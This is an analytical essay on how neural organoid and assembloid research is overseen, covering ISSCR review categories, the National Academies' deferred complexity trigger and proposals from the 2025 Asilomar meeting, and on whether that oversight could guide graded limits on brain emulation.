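# Neural organoid oversight as a precedent for graded limits on brain emulation

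## Lab-grown brain tissue, brain emulation and the question of precedent

Neural organoids are pea-sized, three-dimensional clusters of neural cells that researchers grow from human stem cells to model some features of the developing brain. They are far simpler than a brain, but they contain living human neurons that signal to one another, and they are becoming more elaborate. Scientists, lawyers and bioethicists have therefore begun to ask what anyone would owe to an organoid that could feel something. Brain emulation, the attempt to copy the workings of a particular brain into a computer, raises much the same question about software. The usual plan is to start with very small brains and work upwards. Organoid oversight is a possible precedent for tightening limits along the way, though the people responsible for it may not have worked out how to do so.

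### Growing an organoid

A neural organoid begins as stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. Some laboratories take them from embryos donated by IVF patients. Others prefer induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult skin or blood cells reset to an embryo-like state. The induced cells raise fewer ethical, legal and funding problems, according to *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

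The researcher gets the cells to form a small ball, embeds it in a supportive gel and feeds it. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, describes the rest as "giving a bunch of molecules and waiting around for biology to occur". If researchers don't direct its growth, the ball becomes an "unguided" organoid, a mixture of cell types from several brain regions. To make a "guided" organoid, which resembles a single region such as the cortex, they add particular molecules at particular times over weeks or months. This still sometimes fails, and Kathuria once got brainstem tissue when she was trying to grow one kind of nerve cluster.

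The cells in a neural organoid arrange themselves and form connections without anyone laying them out. Organoids stop growing at a few millimetres because no blood vessels feed the core, but they can survive for years in a laboratory. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), written by a British expert group on ethics and governance, puts the age of the oldest documented cultures at five years.

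A single organoid lacks the orderly long-range connections between regions that most brain function depends on. An assembloid supplies some of them. To make one, researchers grow two or more organoids separately, each under conditions that suit a different region or tissue, then place them side by side until they join and form working connections. *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids* (Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2022) gives the agreed definitions of both terms. One assembloid joined cortex, spinal cord and muscle, and when researchers stimulated the cortical part, the muscle twitched. A four-part version from 2025 models the pathway that carries touch and pain signals from the body to the brain, but a pain signal is not the same as feeling pain. The National Academies point out that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost, where no damage-sensing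 neurons remain, and that a painkiller acting on the brain can abolish pain while damage-sensing neurons keep firing.

Most neural organoid research is medical. For example, researchers studying Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects the heart and brain, used assembloids to watch neurons fail to migrate normally between regions, which nobody can observe in the womb. They identified possible causes and found a drug that restored normal movement in the dish. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the drug is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials. Other laboratories have used organoids to study how Zika virus stunts fetal brain growth, or to screen existing drugs against Alzheimer's disease. Some transplant organoids into rodents, whose blood vessels then feed the human tissue.

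A smaller group wants to compute with neural organoids. In one experiment, a robot scanned Braille letters and converted each into a pattern of electrical stimulation. A machine-learning program could tell the letters apart from the organoids' responses about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with several combined. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to disclose their intended use.

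### Neither a person nor an animal

A company can rent out human neurons with little scrutiny because research ethics in the United States rests largely on one set of rules for human subjects and another for animals, and an organoid is neither a human subject nor an animal.

The human-subject rules protect the cell donor. Under the Common Rule, the federal policy for publicly funded research on people, an institutional review board checks that the donor consented, that their privacy is protected and that researchers respect any limits the donor set. This review is not required if the cells come from a bank that has removed the donor's identity. The animal rules apply once researchers transplant an organoid into an animal, and the committee then considers that animal's pain and care.

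In a 2022 experiment, researchers transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, where the tissue connected to the rats' brains so thoroughly that touching a rat's whiskers made human neurons fire. An animal committee oversees the rats, but, oddly, nobody oversees the same tissue in a dish. Henry Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford University, told Lius in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, "There's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids."

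In 2021 the National Academies found no national law, policy or guidance anywhere that dealt specifically with creating neural organoids. Some American universities have stem cell committees that could consider whether an organoid might be conscious, but the National Academies found very little information about how those committees work. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 covers cells from a person's body but not what a laboratory grows from them outside it, while the law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) includes organoid research in its remit if the research involves people or their tissue, which again protects the donor rather than the organoid.

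Neural organoids are hard to classify in law, which tends to divide the world into subjects, who have rights, and objects, which people can own. *Neural organoids in research*, a 2024 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, places organoids in a grey area where they might turn out to be both.

### Brain emulation and its milestones

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce how a particular brain works, neuron by neuron, closely enough to reproduce what that brain does. A generic neural simulation does not model a particular brain. For example, a neuroscientist can simulate a patch of mouse cortex by taking typical numbers of each cell type and connecting them at typical rates, and the result may behave like cortex in general without matching any individual mouse. An emulation has to start from one animal's actual wiring and add how each cell responds to its inputs,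 and it succeeds only if it does what that animal's brain does.

An emulation milestone is the first adequate emulation of the brain of a given kind of animal. The usual order is worm, fly, zebrafish, mouse, primate, human, which runs from a roundworm with 302 neurons to a human brain with nearly 90 billion. So far, researchers have partial models of the simplest brains on the list. The order roughly tracks how hard each brain is to map and how close the animal is to us. Nobody drew it up as a ranking of moral concern, and it would be a mistake to read it as one without further argument.

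Emulations seem likely to fall into the same regulatory gap as organoids, and even fewer rules may cover them. Mapping a mouse's brain requires killing the mouse, so animal research rules cover the mouse, but the finished model contains no cells to regulate as tissue. The Common Rule does not cover tissue from people who have died, so a human brain that researchers mapped after death could fall outside it even at the donation stage, though other rules might still apply.

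### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

Writers on organoids often use "consciousness" and "sentience" as synonyms. The National Academies noted this and chose to use only "consciousness". It is better to keep the two terms apart, because limits based on them will fall in different places.

Consciousness is the capacity for any experience at all. Much of what a brain does involves no experience. For instance, each eye sends the brain a separate image, but a person experiences only the single scene the brain makes from the two. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics adopted a similar definition of sentience in 2026.

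Suppose an organoid with retinal tissue experienced only brightness whenever a lamp came on, and the experience was neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The organoid would be conscious but not sentient. The reverse is impossible, since feeling pain is itself an experience. Real organoids with retinal tissue do respond to light, but this is not evidence that they see it, and scientists broadly agree that current organoids are too simple to be sentient.

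A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. A laboratory that destroys an organoid against the donor's instructions wrongs the donor, but it wrongs the organoid only if the organoid has moral status. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2024 briefing, people generally agree that a being with interests, such as an interest in avoiding pain, has moral status, but disagree about what part consciousness plays. So a sentient organoid would be a fairly easy case. An organoid that merely experiences brightness is a harder one, because it is not obvious that anything could go well or badly for it. A regulator would protect it if the threshold were consciousness, but not if it were sentience.

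No regulator has drawn either line for organoids in a dish. Emily Jackson, the law professor who chaired the Nuffield group, argues in Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* that new British guidance should develop a shared definition of sentience and identify the features that may indicate it. Her request is sensible, and it implies that the field hasn't agreed on the definition or the features.

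### What a precedent can carry over

A regulatory precedent is an earlier decision that people cite to argue that a new case deserves similar treatment. They may want to reuse a rule, a procedure or a reason from that decision. Unlike a court precedent, which can bind later judges, a regulatory precedent isn't binding on anyone.

Under British guidance on human material in animals, the government should not license experiments in which an embryo made from mixed monkey and human stem cells develops beyond 14 days or the first signs of the primitive streak, an early line of cells along which the body begins to form. The guidance allows for an exception if there is persuasive evidence. This rule cannot be applied to brain emulations as it stands because they will never have a primitive streak.

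Oversight procedures are easier to apply to a new field than specific limits are. The National Academies describe a three-tiered approach that sorts research into work that existing boards can approve, work that needs additional review and work that should not go ahead for now. National Academies committees have recommended this approach for human genome editing, and Germany, Britain and Canada have adopted versions for research that puts human cells in animals. Each kept the three tiers but assigned different experiments to them. Emulations could be sorted the same way, but the approach does not settle which tier a mouse emulation belongs in.

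The reasoning behind protections for one kind of subject can also be applied to another. When British researchers reviewed the evidence on whether crabs, lobsters and octopuses can suffer, they worked from the precautionary principle that uncertainty about sentience should not delay proportionate protection against severe threats to welfare. Their approach influenced the decision to protect those animals by law. Two of the reviewers, Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, had already applied the same principle to organoids. The review's criteria would be harder to apply to organoids, because some of them concerned behaviour, and an organoid in a dish shows almost none.

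The tiers used in organoid oversight, the specific rules, and the reasons for caution can each carry over to brain emulation without the others. Showing that three tiers would suit emulation research does not show that any organoid rule fits it, or that the reasons for caution about living tissue hold for software.

### Do limits on organoids tighten at all?

On a first look, the common assumption that limits on neural organoids tighten step by step seems poorly supported. It needs checking before anyone uses it as a precedent for tightening limits on brain emulations step by step as they come closer to the human brain.

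The National Academies sorted examples of organoid research into three tiers based on the donor's consent, regardless of how complex the organoid is. Growing organoids from a patient's cells to study disease can proceed under existing oversight. An experiment may need additional review if it is unclear what the donor agreed to, and it should not proceed if it violates those terms. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are influential across much of the world, exempts neural organoids from specialised review. It asks for review in proportion to complexity only for embryo models, which are stem cell structures that imitate early embryos.

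Oversight of transplants comes closer to a graded system. Putting human neural cells into a mouse can go ahead under ordinary animal oversight, whereas putting large numbers of them into the cortex of a newborn macaque, where they might alter its behaviour, may need additional review. But the concern there is what happens to an animal that the law already protects.

For organoids in a dish, limits that tighten with complexity are so far mostly a proposal. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants a framework that would flag models with possible signs of sentience for extra, mandatory ethical review. In July 2026, the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) reported an agreement to set up an alliance that will develop best practice guidance, expected to cover sentience among other topics.

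## How the stem cell guidelines sort research into levels of review

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) sorts stem cell research into five levels of review. The levels depend on what researchers make and what they plan to do with it, whereas the National Academies' three tiers depended mostly on the donor's consent. The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sets out the current levels.

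| Category | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Ordinary laboratory oversight, with no specialised review | Resetting adult skin cells to an embryo-like state |
| 1B | Researchers report the work to the specialised review body, which does not normally take it further | Putting human stem cells into an animal embryo and growing it briefly in a dish |
| 2 | The specialised review body must approve the work and monitor it | Growing a donated IVF embryo in a dish for up to 14 days |
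| 3A | Nobody should do the work at this time | Starting a pregnancy with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells |
| 3B | Prohibited | Placing a cloned human embryo in a uterus |

A laboratory's existing committees are supposed to confirm that a project belongs in category 1A. If it does, the project is exempt from specialised review, in which scientists, ethicists, legal experts and members of the public examine the work and keep monitoring it.

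Research on growing human eggs from stem cells shows how a project can move up the levels. A scientist who makes the eggs without trying to fertilise them only has to report the work (1B). Fertilising them in a dish creates a human embryo, so that step needs approval (2), and using the embryo to start a pregnancy is not currently allowed (3A). The scientist chooses each of these steps and knows beforehand that the level will change, but an unfertilised egg may occasionally start developing by itself. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021), which explains the ISSCR working group's reasoning for these rules, suggests that researchers report any such embryo so that the review body can decide whether the project should move up.

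Categories 3A and 3B both cover prohibited research. Work in 3A is currently unsafe or raises unresolved ethical issues, but the ISSCR accepts that there may be good reasons to do it later. For example, eggs grown from stem cells might help people whose childhood cancer treatment left them infertile. Work in 3B lacks a compelling scientific rationale or is widely considered unethical, and the ISSCR gives no conditions for lifting the ban. The two were a single category until 2021, and splitting them let the ISSCR refuse something for now without implying that it always would. It didn't specify who decides when the issues in 3A are resolved, so it is hard to predict how long a 3A ban will last.

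All research that the ISSCR guidelines place above category 1A concerns embryos, embryo-like structures, eggs, sperm or pregnancy. The level of review doesn't depend on how much neural tissue a project involves or what that tissue can do, so a neural organoid can become much larger and more active without moving to a higher level.

### The exemption for neural organoids

The ISSCR puts organoids in culture in category 1A, alongside routine cell culture, citing a lack of biological evidence of "issues of concern, such as consciousness or pain perception" in organoids that model the central nervous system. It also warns researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids become more complex, either because they mature for a long time or because someone joins several together.

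The warning covers the right developments, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. No age or number of joined parts moves a project up to 1B. Both developments are also well under way. Scientists, ethicists and others met in California for the 2025 Asilomar Conference. In the conference's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), Brie Linkenhoker writes that researchers have kept organoids alive for nearly two years and typically join two to four kinds in an assembloid. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives a higher figure, five years, for the oldest cultures. A researcher with a two-year-old assembloid can't tell from the ISSCR's warning whether it applies to her yet.

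The ISSCR (2025) confirms that its August 2025 update changed only the sections on embryo models, and the organoid passage has exactly the same wording as in the previous edition (ISSCR, 2021). The ISSCR's board approved the 2021 edition in December 2020, so the passage's "at this time" can refer to no later than that month. The conclusion may well still be right, given how simple current organoids are, but the 2025 date is not evidence that the ISSCR looked at the question again.

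Linkenhoker describes the levels as running "from simple reporting to specialized oversight to outright prohibition", which leaves out the ISSCR's exempt level. She also lists a proposal for triggers that would require "mandatory ethical review rather than simple reporting". The ISSCR doesn't require laboratories to report organoid work, though a reader could easily conclude from her account that it does. Reporting belongs to 1B, while organoid work falls in 1A, where the nearest thing is a recommendation to consult a committee about which category a new proposal falls into. Without required reporting, review bodies may have no record of how complex organoids are becoming.

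The ISSCR also handles uncertainty differently in 3A, where an unresolved ethical issue is enough to stop the work. The difference is defensible, because a child born from unsafe eggs would certainly be able to suffer, while a present-day organoid almost certainly can't. But the exemption then depends on a judgement about how likely organoids are to be conscious, and the ISSCR doesn't say how likely that would have to be before they moved up a level.

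### Stricter rules for embryo models

The ISSCR is much stricter about embryo models. It places every three-dimensional, spatially organised one in category 2, and the review should be "proportionate to the degree of complexity of the model" (Recommendation 2.2.2.2).

Suppose a laboratory wants to study how the head-to-tail axis forms, using a model that includes the cells that would build a placenta. It would have to justify the project scientifically and explain why a simpler model without those cells wouldn't be enough. It would also have to propose a time limit tied to a developmental milestone, such as the appearance of the primitive streak. The ISSCR rules out open-ended culture. The committee would approve the work in stages and expect regular reports. It could consider an extension only if those reports were up to date.

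The ISSCR doesn't define complexity or explain how much extra review a complex model should get, so two committees could treat the same model quite differently. The recommendation still requires researchers to show that their project needs a model as complex as the one they propose. The guidelines don't require this of neural organoid researchers, who can join four organoids where two would be enough and keep the result alive for as long as they are able to.

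### A dividing line that lasted four years

Category 2 used to cover only some three-dimensional embryo models. Before 2021 the ISSCR relied partly on "organismal potential", roughly whether a structure could develop into a whole organism, but that proved hard to define. In 2021 it began sorting models by the cells they contained. An "integrated" model contained the cells that form the embryo itself and those that form its supporting tissues, such as the placenta and yolk sac, and it needed specialised review. A "non-integrated" model lacked some or all of the supporting cells, and researchers only had to report it.

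This line was reasonable at the time, because a model without the supporting cells seemed unlikely to implant in a uterus or organise itself into anything like a whole embryo. But scientists had published few embryo models, most of them made from mouse cells, so the ISSCR had to guess how human models would develop.

According to *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen et al., 2025), the ISSCR had expected researchers to start with the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the uterus, and work forwards from there. Several laboratories instead directly modelled the embryo around or after implantation. Their models could form an organised yolk sac or primitive streak, and did not need placenta-forming cells to develop embryo-like organisation. Even simple models with no supporting tissue could produce complex embryonic structures if researchers supplied the chemical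 signals that tissue would normally provide. A committee could still check which cells a model contained, but could no longer use this to judge how far the model might develop.

The working group therefore proposed moving all the three-dimensional models into category 2. It also proposed moving two-dimensional cultures down to 1A, which would loosen their review. The ISSCR adopted the changes in August 2025, about two months after the proposal. It had usually revised the guidelines all at once every few years, but it now intends to make more targeted updates like this one (ISSCR, 2025). It could presumably reconsider neural organoids without waiting for a full revision.

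Nobody had to be evading the old line for it to fail. The presence of a component is easy to check but is only a proxy for what people care about, and scientists trying to build a better model will find other ways to get the same result. A rule that applied only to organoids containing a particular brain region, or only to emulations with a simulated body, could fail for the same reason.

The ISSCR still draws a structural line, "three-dimensional and spatially organised", but it is much broader than the previous one. It brings nearly all the worrying cases before a committee, which can then decide how much review each one needs. This seems more robust than a single precise line, though it creates paperwork for models that don't worry anyone.

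This system also has gaps because committees usually review one protocol at a time, as Lewis and Holm (2026) point out in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*. A laboratory could develop placental tissue, an artificial uterine lining and other components under separate exempt protocols, and specialised review might not begin until it combined them into an embryo model. Lewis and Holm propose a "consultation trigger", under which researchers would notify the committee when they planned a step expected to make a later embryo model more integrated. The committee would then decide from a short written justification whether to carry out a full review.

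Lewis and Holm deliberately exclude ordinary organoid research from their trigger for further review. But researchers build neural assembloids in the same modular way, and joining the parts doesn't trigger further review under the current guidelines either.

The boundary between embryo models and other structures is also unclear. Clark and colleagues list neuruloids, which imitate the early formation of the nervous system, among the models that need specialised review. Yet the guidelines exempt models of "neural tube structures", and the neural tube is the part of the embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Lewis and Holm would count a three-dimensional structure as an embryo model if researchers made it from embryo-like stem cells and designed it to reproduce the organisation or milestones of an embryo, even briefly. Under that definition, a young neuruloid would need specialised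 review and a two-year-old cortical organoid would not, although the organoid is presumably more likely to have experiences.

Lewis and Holm complain that the ISSCR doesn't explain the ethical reasons for its limits on embryo models. A time limit might be meant to stop a model from acquiring moral status, to keep the public's trust, or to prevent a pregnancy by other means. These reasons have different implications for a brain emulation, so it is hard to argue that the limit should carry over unless we know which one the ISSCR had in mind.

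### The 14-day limit

The best-known limit on research with human embryos is the 14-day rule, which lets researchers keep an embryo alive in a dish until 14 days after fertilisation or until the primitive streak forms, whichever comes first. A British committee of inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a limit of this kind in 1984.

Clark and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but it coincides with real changes in the embryo. Before this point the body axis and nervous system have not begun to form, and after it the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was a compromise between people with deeply held, incompatible beliefs about the moral status of embryos, and it let some valuable research go ahead within bounds the public could accept.

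This compromise barely restricted scientists until 2016, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than about a week. That year, researchers reported methods that could sustain human embryos for nearly two weeks. By 2019, others had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, which suggested that human embryos could survive past the limit too.

The ISSCR working group debated for months whether to extend the 14-day limit on culturing human embryos. Those in favour of keeping the limit argued that researchers had only just become able to study the second week and still had plenty to learn from it. They also thought scientists should first show the public what the original compromise had achieved. Those in favour of extending it argued that scientists know very little about the following two weeks, when many pregnancies fail and several congenital diseases begin. Embryos from this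 period would also let researchers check whether their embryo models were accurate.

Most of the group favoured an extension, and everyone agreed to take longer culture off the list of prohibited research. The ISSCR now calls on scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about longer culture. A review body could consider a proposal only where the public broadly supported the research and the law allowed it, and researchers would have to use as few embryos as possible. Several countries ban longer culture by law and many others restrict it, and the ISSCR's change did not affect those rules.

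The ceiling held for decades, largely because nobody could reach it, and the ISSCR relaxed its own version about five years after researchers got close. People could probably agree on a ceiling for human brain emulation fairly easily today, when they would give up nothing by doing so, but the ceiling would be much harder to keep once someone was close to building an emulation.

Before 2021, the ISSCR's ban on culture beyond 14 days also covered organised embryo-like structures. The working group decided that the limit should not apply to embryo models, partly because the 14 days are counted from fertilisation, which models don't undergo. The ISSCR now ties time limits for these models to developmental milestones. Brain emulations don't have a natural starting point either, so limits on them would also have to depend on something other than age.

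### Transplants into animals

Transplanting human cells into an animal that has already been born falls in Category 1A, so it is exempt from specialised review. But if the cells go into the brain or spinal cord, Recommendation 2.2.1.1 requires the institution's animal research committee to review the project with help from someone who knows stem cell or developmental biology.

Researchers first have to establish what is normal for the animals. They then run a small pilot study to see whether the transplant affects the animals' welfare, and keep recording anything unusual for the species. The committee must be able to change the experiment while it is under way or withdraw the animals. A review body for organoids in a dish could not easily copy this monitoring, because it wouldn't have a healthy animal for comparison.

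*Human brain tissue grows and connects inside engineered mice* (Delange, 2026) describes a recent case in which researchers implanted human brain organoids in mice engineered to lack a cerebral cortex, and the human tissue grew and connected with the animals' nervous systems. In *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026), the president of the Dana Foundation, which funds work on neuroscience and society, responded to this study by asking when research needs expertise beyond a committee's usual scope. The ISSCR only partly answers this question, since it requires a stem cell or developmental biologist for such a project but lets each institution decide whether the project also needs an ethicist.

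The rules are stricter if researchers put human stem cells into an animal embryo or fetus and let it develop in a uterus. This is category 2 research, and the ISSCR forbids the use of apes. Researchers must stop at set points to measure how many human cells the animal contains and where those cells have gone before letting it develop to birth. This is perhaps the ISSCR rule most like the emulation milestones, since researchers must examine one stage before they start the next.

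### Review bodies and enforcement

A specialised review body must include scientists or doctors with relevant expertise, some of whom have no part in the project, as well as ethicists, people who know the local law, and members of the community who don't work for the institution. The body can be a university committee, a national regulator or some combination. The ISSCR's examples of relevant expertise are stem cell biology, assisted reproduction, developmental biology and clinical medicine, but not neuroscience. This makes sense for a body that mainly reviews embryo research, but it would need extra members before it could judge whether an organoid might be conscious.

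The guidelines are not legally binding. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (Jackson, 2024), by the law professor who later chaired the Nuffield group, describes them as "soft law". The ISSCR relies on universities and the profession to regulate themselves, with some pressure from funders and journals. It wants funders to pledge to follow the guidelines and to require the same of the institutions they support. Journal editors may ask to see research protocols, and authors should state that they obtained approval. For embryo models, the ISSCR also recommends that papers and grant proposals give the category of the research.

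These measures put some pressure on university scientists who need grants and publications, but much less on companies that pay for their own research and don't publish it. In 2025 the ISSCR prohibited attempts to grow an embryo model to viability in an artificial womb, and explicitly applied the ban to commercial work. Clark and colleagues had proposed this partly because commercial groups were raising the possibility. But the ISSCR can't compel a company to comply, and its guidelines don't provide for penalties. They don't provide for audits either, so it is difficult to know how many laboratories follow them.

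National law sometimes adds its own requirements. In Britain, a laboratory needs a licence to derive stem cells from an embryo. But Jackson notes that research on existing cell lines doesn't need approval from a research ethics committee, and most neural organoids come from existing cell lines.

Better enforcement of the ISSCR guidelines would change very little for neural organoids while they remain in category 1A, because a laboratory could comply fully and still grow the most complex assembloid it can make without telling a specialised review body.

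## Oversight deferred until organoids become more complex

The ISSCR exempts neural organoids from specialised review and doesn't say what would end the exemption. The National Academies committee that studied organoids in 2021 did give a condition, finding that they would not raise issues requiring additional oversight "until and unless they become significantly more complex". Complexity is therefore a deferred trigger, which has no effect now but could later move organoids to a stricter level of review. Five years later, there is still no agreed way to tell whether the condition has been met, and much recent work on organoid governance has focused on finding someone to monitor the field.

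### The committee's task

The Dana Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, funded the study. They asked the committee to review the science, its benefits and risks, the ethical issues and the kinds of oversight that might be suitable. They also asked how large or complex an organoid would need to be to attain "enhanced or human awareness", and whether there are thresholds at which organoids become objects of greater moral concern.

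According to the National Academies, the sponsors directed the committee to give consensus findings but no specific recommendations. Many National Academies reports do make recommendations, so this was a real restriction, and it probably explains some of the vagueness. The committee could observe that no American public body was responsible for monitoring the field, but it couldn't recommend creating one. The line about complexity is, strictly speaking, a forecast of when problems will arise, but people more or less have to use it as a rule because the sponsors hadn't asked the committee to write one.

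### The findings on complexity and oversight

Based on current organoids, the committee judged it "extremely unlikely" that in the foreseeable future they would have anything scientists would recognise as awareness, consciousness, emotion or pain. Organoids therefore appeared to have no more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish (finding III.5). The committee expected organoids to keep getting larger and more complex, and said their moral standing would need revisiting regularly as scientists develop significantly more complex ones.

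It also said there was only a remote chance of growing anything that worked much like a mature human brain. That prediction is fair, but a mature human brain is a high standard for comparison. Mice can feel pain with much simpler brains, so an organoid might in principle become sentient long before it resembled a mature human brain.

The deferred trigger (finding V.2) follows from this view of present-day organoids. The committee also found that some future research, including work on more complex organoids, would benefit from ethical discussion beyond the review of individual projects (finding V.5). Possible safeguards included pilot studies followed by a fresh evaluation, new ways of monitoring what research animals can do, and a moratorium on certain experiments. The committee saw advantages in holding these discussions nationally, where people with a wider range of views and expertise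 could take part.

No national or governmental body in the United States had the task of periodically reviewing the state of this science (finding V.6), though professional organisations such as the ISSCR did so from time to time. The lack of a responsible public body fits badly with finding III.5, because somebody needs to revisit the moral standing of organoids regularly.

The committee also described the three-tiered system that other fields use (finding V.7). It liked the system because it lets uncontroversial projects go ahead without extra paperwork and reviewers concentrate on those that need special expertise.

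### What the trigger leaves out

The findings don't include a measure for deciding when organoids have become "significantly more complex." If a laboratory that grew single cortical organoids in 2021 now joins four different organoids and keeps the result alive for two years, most people would probably say its work has become significantly more complex. But complexity could be measured by neurons, cell types, connected regions or months in culture, and these measures might conflict. A five-year-old organoid that models only the cortex, for example, could be more mature than a young assembloid with four regions.

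There is no threshold either. Organoids tend to become more complex in small steps, so a committee that compared each project only with the previous one could approve them all without noticing a significant change, even if the latest organoids were nothing like those of 2021.

The findings don't name anyone to do the checking. A researcher could decide for herself that her organoids aren't complex enough yet.

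It is also unclear what should happen once organoids become complex enough for "additional oversight", which could mean anything from filling in a form to stopping the experiment. The safeguards in finding V.5 are easier to use on animals with transplants, since a veterinarian can look for unusual behaviour in a mouse. The committee accepted that recordings of neural activity are not enough to show whether an organoid is conscious, so a pilot study on an organoid in a dish might be inconclusive. The three tiers could specify some of the oversight, but the committee sorted its organoid examples by the donor's consent, so the examples don't show which tier a much more complex organoid belongs in.

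The same wording would be slightly easier to apply to brain emulation, because an emulation reproduces the brain of a known kind of animal, such as a fly or a mouse. But a regulator would still have to decide which animal counts as significantly more complex, who checks whether an emulation has reached that level, and what happens if it has.

### Should the committee have been more specific?

Leaving the details open is defensible. Nobody had a good way to test an organoid for consciousness in 2021, so a precise neuron threshold would have looked more scientific than it was. It might also have soon become outdated. The ISSCR's distinction between types of embryo model lasted only four years before scientific advances made it obsolete, and a threshold for organoids would have rested on even weaker evidence.

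Unnecessary limits on organoid research would also do harm. The committee found strong moral arguments for the research, since brain disorders cause enormous suffering and few have highly effective treatments. If the chance that a present-day organoid can suffer is extremely small, delaying the research to protect organoids seems likely to do more harm than good.

In a commentary for the Progress Educational Trust, Jackson gives another reason for caution about writing detailed rules into law. She argues that law reform is slow and inflexible while science moves unpredictably, so a law about one technology can quickly become obsolete.

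These are good arguments against a fixed ceiling, but much weaker ones against a monitoring body or a reporting requirement. A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it only triggers a review. For example, laboratories might have to notify a committee whenever they join more than three organoids or keep one alive for over a year. If three were the wrong number, the harm would be some wasted paperwork. The 14-day limit on embryo culture is also somewhat arbitrary, and it worked well enough for decades.

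Waiting also makes the eventual decision harder. By the time organoids are complex enough to worry people, researchers and companies will have built careers and products around them, and will have a strong incentive to say that the threshold is still some way off. They could sincerely believe this, because "significantly" is vague enough to allow it.

Researchers have their own reasons to want oversight. Jackson warns that research that seems to be advancing without ethical safeguards can damage public trust, and that rapid scientific change can prompt sudden, disproportionate policies that halt research altogether. Laboratories that object to minor requirements now, such as filling out a short form, might therefore face a moratorium later.

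The committee was probably right not to pick a threshold in 2021. Having no one monitor the research is much harder to defend, because recording how many laboratories grow assembloids, how many parts they join and how long they keep them doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

### The call for a continuing watch

Some researchers wanted guidance well before the National Academies study. Collins writes in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, who helped pioneer these models, first called for guidelines in 2018 with Henry Greely and others. The field then moved so fast that it was hard to keep specific guidelines up to date.

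Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) called for a continuing international process in their *Science* article, *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*. Either existing organisations or a new one would run it. The process would collect and share information about organoids, assembloids and their transplantation into animals, encourage researchers and the public to discuss the ethics, and offer guidance when needed.

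Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist and one of the 17 authors, had chaired the ISSCR's subcommittee on organoids and chimeras for the 2021 guidelines. So at least one person who worked on the ISSCR's organoid rules also thinks the field needs someone to keep watching it.

The article appeared on 6 November 2025, four days before the Asilomar conference, which brought together more than 70 people, including patient advocates and journalists. The organisers chose the venue partly because scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. Greely told Lius that he didn't expect the new meeting to solve everything, but hoped it could help set up "a framework for watching, thinking, and acting".

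### Why the existing bodies can't keep watch

The report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference explains why participants weren't satisfied with existing oversight bodies. University committees review projects one at a time, as researchers submit them, and usually can't track the combined work of many laboratories. One working group said, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done."

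The ISSCR looks at the whole field, but participants counted only three substantial revisions of its guidelines in 18 years. Several also doubted that it has the expertise to judge sentience. Its plan for more targeted updates could shorten the delay between revisions, but it wouldn't address the doubts about expertise.

The National Academies' 2021 committee wanted regular reassessment, but it disbanded after finishing its report and can't do this itself. The Academies produce such reports only when someone pays for them, and participants pointed out that the Academies may never write another on organoids.

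Participants saw human genome editing as a warning. Several international organisations studied heritable editing from 2015 onwards and largely agreed that it was still too risky, but according to one participant, few if any of them give the subject continuing attention. Perhaps this lapse hasn't mattered much, because scientists do little heritable editing at present. A similar lapse would be more serious for organoid research, which is growing in hundreds of laboratories and is likely to continue for decades.

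Participants disagreed about who should take over. In The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, the sociologist John Evans favours guidelines without legal penalties, reviewed perhaps every three years or more. A scientist who ignored them would have to answer to colleagues. Kate MacDuffie, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, would build on the stem cell committees that many American universities already have. Some of these now review all neural organoid research, which is more than the ISSCR asks of them. But other universities have no such committee, many committees lack resources, and each operates as "a bit of an island".

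Karola Kreitmair, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wants a permanent international body, along with regional advisory groups that would help universities with particular projects. She suggests four to six groups for the United States. Her proposal would cost the most of the three, but it also seems the most complete, because the international body could notice a trend that no single university would see and the regional groups could help a committee respond to it.

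### Triggers without thresholds

The Asilomar participants proposed several ways to monitor organoids, including comparing them with simple animals that show evident signs of sentience and watching for particular capabilities, such as sustained rhythmic activity. They also suggested defining review triggers, which are combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review mandatory.

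This would supply most of what the National Academies' trigger lacked. A combination of features could serve as a measure, mandatory review is a definite consequence, and the proposed system would do the monitoring. But the participants didn't say which combinations should count. Linkenhoker's report leaves the thresholds to a parallel academic discussion, which could refine them over time while others set up a working guidance system.

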